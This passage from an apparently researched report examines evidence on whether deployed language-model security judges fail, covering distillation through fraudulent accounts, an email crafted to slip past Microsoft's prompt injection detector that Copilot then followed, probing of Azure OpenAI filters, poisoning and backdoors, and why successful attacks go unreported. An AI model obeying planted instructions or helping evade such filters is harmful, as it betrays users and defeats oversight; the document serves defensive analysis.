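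According to another entry in MITRE's ATLAS, the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax sent more than 16 million queries to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They wanted to copy Claude's abilities, not to evade a filter. But an attacker probing a filter in the earlier example of strict bans needed only about 20,000 accounts, so needing that many would not stop every well-funded attacker.

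Finally, ATLAS describes an exercise that combined planted content with evasion of a classifier. Researchers worded an email to get past Microsoft's prompt injection detector and sent it to a Microsoft 365 inbox. Microsoft's Copilot assistant later retrieved the email and followed its hidden instructions, so the detector evidently failed to stop it. ATLAS mentions no real victim in this case and does not specify what kind of model the detector was.

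### No confirmed failure of a language-model judge

None of these records confirms that a version change, poisoning or probing caused a deployed language-model judge to return a wrong security verdict. Probing comes closest, because the only unconfirmed detail in the Storm-2139 case is whether the filter was a language model.

| Threat | Best-documented case in service | What somebody observed | Evidence about language-model judges |
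| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version change | Anthropic's faults in 2025 | The causes of most faults, and worse answers | Laboratory tests only |
| Training poisoning | False "not spam" reports to Gmail | Attempts, but no reported effect | Laboratory tests only |
| Retrieval poisoning | Promotional prompts for assistants' memories | Attempts with varying effects, none on a security verdict | Laboratory tests, and an exercise against Copilot whose detector may have been one |
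| Probing | Storm-2139 and the Azure OpenAI filters | Repeated attempts and successful evasion | Tests on commercial systems, and possibly this case |

Prompt injection is the only attack that criminals have clearly aimed at language-model judges, but the reports on it do not confirm that a deployed judge missed an attack either. Input drift is missing from the table because no operator in these records published a classifier's false negative rate over time, so the evidence for gradual decline still comes from replays.

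### Why successful attacks may be missing

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Suppose 100 malicious packages contain text meant to deceive a scanner, which flags 80 of them. Its developers examine those 80 and report, correctly, that the text failed in every one. If the scanner had flagged only 30, they would still have reported that the text failed in every package they examined. Successful attempts are recorded only if another tool or a victim discovers the malware later and someone then checks the scanner's verdict.

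After a break-in, investigators need to know how the attacker got in and what was stolen. They can often answer both questions without explaining why a classifier passed a particular file, so that step is easy to skip. If a backdoor was responsible, they would have to test the classifier with and without the trigger to discover it, but even a careful operator may no longer be able to run the version that gave the verdict.

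Commercial interests also affect which attacks are reported. Koi Security, JFrog and Microsoft sell security products, so they benefit from publicising attacks that those products can detect. Their reports may still be accurate, and other researchers can examine the same packages. But a vendor has much less reason to publish an attack that its own product missed. Cylance's failure became public because outside researchers found it.

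Companies that host models also choose what to disclose. Anthropic wrote that it does not usually publish so much technical detail about its infrastructure. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes to their models, none gave details. The two version changes described above therefore show what can happen, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

Incident databases add errors of their own. Counting only the cases that PromptRiskDB labels "incidents" would include a failed attack and omit a successful one. *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection* labels the Skynet sample an "incident", even though its embedded prompt failed on both models tested. *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* labels the Cylance case an "exercise", even though the researchers defeated a commercial product.

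Details can also change when one organisation summarises another's work. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the planted prompts to more than 50 companies, but Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies.
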